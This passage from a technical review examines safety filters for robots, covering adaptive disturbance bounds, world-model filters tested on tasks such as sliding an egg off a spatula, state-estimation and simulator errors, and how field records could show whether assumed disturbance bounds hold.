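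The adaptive filter relies on the next disturbance resembling recent ones, so it no longer guarantees safety against a fixed set of disturbances. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the remaining collisions to disturbances that exceed the estimated bound and to the delay before the bound reflects a change. Half a second after a robot moving at 2 m/s steps onto a slippery patch, it has travelled a metre, but the latest two-second average includes only a quarter of the true disturbance.

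The method also remained too cautious. In narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to switch off the correction for network errors and ignore all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. They attribute part of this caution to treating model error as adversarial.

### When the robot learns its model from images

Engineers have no equations for an egg sliding off an oily spatula. A robot can instead learn a world model, which compresses camera images into a latent state and predicts how actions change it. The latent state may contain a thousand numbers, none of which is simply a position or a speed. A disturbance bound in newtons therefore has no meaning in the latent state, and a small change to the numbers may not correspond to anything that could physically happen.

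Seo and Bajcsy define the disturbance through their world model's uncertainty. The model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The adversary may replace it with another distribution that is close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that leads to latent states resembling the training data. They set both limits using held-out runs, so that every real step should fall within the limits in all but a chosen share of new runs. Training enforces the limits only through penalties, so the adversary can still exceed them slightly.

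The first test of the method used a simulated car with a known exact solution. The car drove at 1 m/s, and the disturbance could shift its velocity by up to 0.3 m/s along each axis. The filters in the table differ in how they treat the model's uncertainty.

| Filter | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
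| Worst of 10 random predictions | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| Average of the worst 5% of predictions | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Calibrated adversary | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Same adversary, half the permitted divergence | 27.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Same adversary, twice the permitted divergence | 0.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Same adversary, no limit on unfamiliar states | 0.0% | 75.9% | – |

The third filter is probabilistic, and it failed four times as often as the calibrated adversary. But Seo and Bajcsy scored every filter against the exact worst-case solution, which favours worst-case methods, and the probabilistic filter learned from a limited number of random samples. The last three rows show that the filter's accuracy depends heavily on the bound. Halving the bound made the filter miss over a quarter of the unsafe states, and doubling it led to most of the safe ones being rejected.

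In a second simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another while the block's mass, friction and bounciness varied. With one task policy, the filter cut failures from 54 to 19 per cent and raised completed tasks from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the robot never completed the task, because the adversary could always come up with a scenario that ended in failure.

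The hardware task was to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without flipping it, and the three spatula surfaces differed in friction. This experiment produced the drop in failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. The calibration used only 50 runs. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their adversary cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned to represent. If the egg slides off every spatula in the training data, the filter will not account for one that the egg sticks to.

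### Correcting a wrong prediction

The successor to the quadruped work measures such surprises as they happen. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the next camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error e. Their filter then judges a proposed action by the lowest safety value within a radius q of the predicted next state:

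V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

The radius depends on recent errors. It grows when an error exceeds it and slowly shrinks while errors stay within it. A separate set of test runs determines the largest permitted radius, which the filter uses before it has collected any errors.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. With either of two competing filters, the car hit the obstacle. One filter measured disagreement among several learned predictors, but they all made similar wrong predictions. The other compared the critic with its training target, which came from the same faulty model. The measured prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away in time.

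They also ran 480 hardware trials in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato toward a bin. The arm replayed recorded motions, some of which would miss the bin without a filter. When the world model received images ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), their filter rescued twice as many of these failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar mismatches, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures but often stalled before finishing the task.

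The theorem is weak at the settings used in the hardware tests. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, it guarantees with 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 56 per cent of steps. It also assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. The radius covers the error in one predicted step, while the safety value V is computed over a much longer horizon with the same wrong model. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee. The evidence for it comes from the experiments, which show that a measured error can reveal a failure even when the model is confident.

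### Errors in the state estimate and the simulator

Even a correct model makes wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state. Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks on the simulator's true state, but on the physical robots the networks received a state estimated from onboard sensors. They suggest that designers can allow for moderate estimation errors by enlarging the failure set and the disturbance bound.

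Enlarging the failure set by a fixed amount works well for an error in the cart's position. If the estimate may be off by 10 cm, moving the wall 10 cm closer in the model covers the error exactly. An error in speed is harder to cover because the extra distance needed depends on the cart's speed. If the true speed may be 0.2 m/s above the estimate, the cart needs an extra 15 cm at 1 m/s and 41 cm at 3 m/s. A fixed enlargement is therefore either too small at high speed or larger than necessary at low speed.

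Enlarging the disturbance bound to cover estimation error can be worse. If the estimated speed jumps by 0.2 m/s between two steps 0.1 s apart, the jump looks like an acceleration of 2 m/s², as large as the braking deceleration. A bound that allowed this at every step would leave no moving cart safe at any distance, even though an estimation error that stays within 0.2 m/s does not accumulate as the effect of a real push would. Tracking all the states the robot might be in and checking each one is better. Nguyen and colleagues recommend filters of this kind for larger uncertainties, such as sensor faults or hidden objects, and note that research on them is still under way.

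Old measurements cause a similar problem. If the cart is moving toward the wall at 3 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s makes the filter's estimate of its distance from the wall 30 cm too large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that too much delay in perception can invalidate a safety guarantee.

When a simulator omits motor lag, its error depends on earlier commands. In simulations by So and colleagues, six robots had to swap places with a lag that was absent from training. The effort-based filter kept the best trade-off as the lag grew. The filter with a bound on each step handled moderate lag but deteriorated sharply beyond that. An enlarged bound can therefore compensate for some simulator error, but engineers need to test how much.

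### What would settle the dispute

Robots in service could record the size of the disturbances they encounter. After each step, a program would calculate the smallest disturbance d that explains the observed change under the model. If a cart is commanded to brake at 2 m/s² but slows at only 1.3 m/s², the disturbance was 0.7 m/s². One such reading would be enough to show that an assumed bound of 0.5 m/s² is too low, unless sensor error could explain it.

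A record without violations proves less. After 1,000 hours without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 330 hours at 95 per cent confidence, even if all hours are alike. The record also covers only what the robot has done. *Physical AI* cautions that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. A cart that has never braked harder than 1 m/s² may follow its model perfectly, but that does not show whether its brakes can deliver 2 m/s².

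These records would also show why robots fail. If a robot falls while every disturbance is within the bound, the check or the fallback is at fault, but even a perfect check could have failed if a disturbance exceeded the bound. Records from many robots would help designers choose between worst-case and probabilistic design. A fixed bound is practical if the sizes of the disturbances level off at a physical limit. If larger disturbances keep occurring, but less often, any practical bound will sometimes be exceeded, and designers should state how often they expect that to happen.

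Filters also need tests of how quickly they detect that their assumptions have failed. Engineers could deliberately add a payload, oil the floor or delay the camera, then compare the time until the alarm with the time left to act, which can be very short. For example, if the disturbance doubles from 0.5 to 1 m/s² while the cart is coasting at 3 m/s, 5 m from the wall, the cart must start braking in less than a tenth of a second to avoid a crash.

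Slowing down in unfamiliar conditions gives the robot more time and makes a wider disturbance bound practical. Against a disturbance of 1.5 m/s², the cart needs 9 m to stop from 3 m/s, but only 1 m from 1 m/s.
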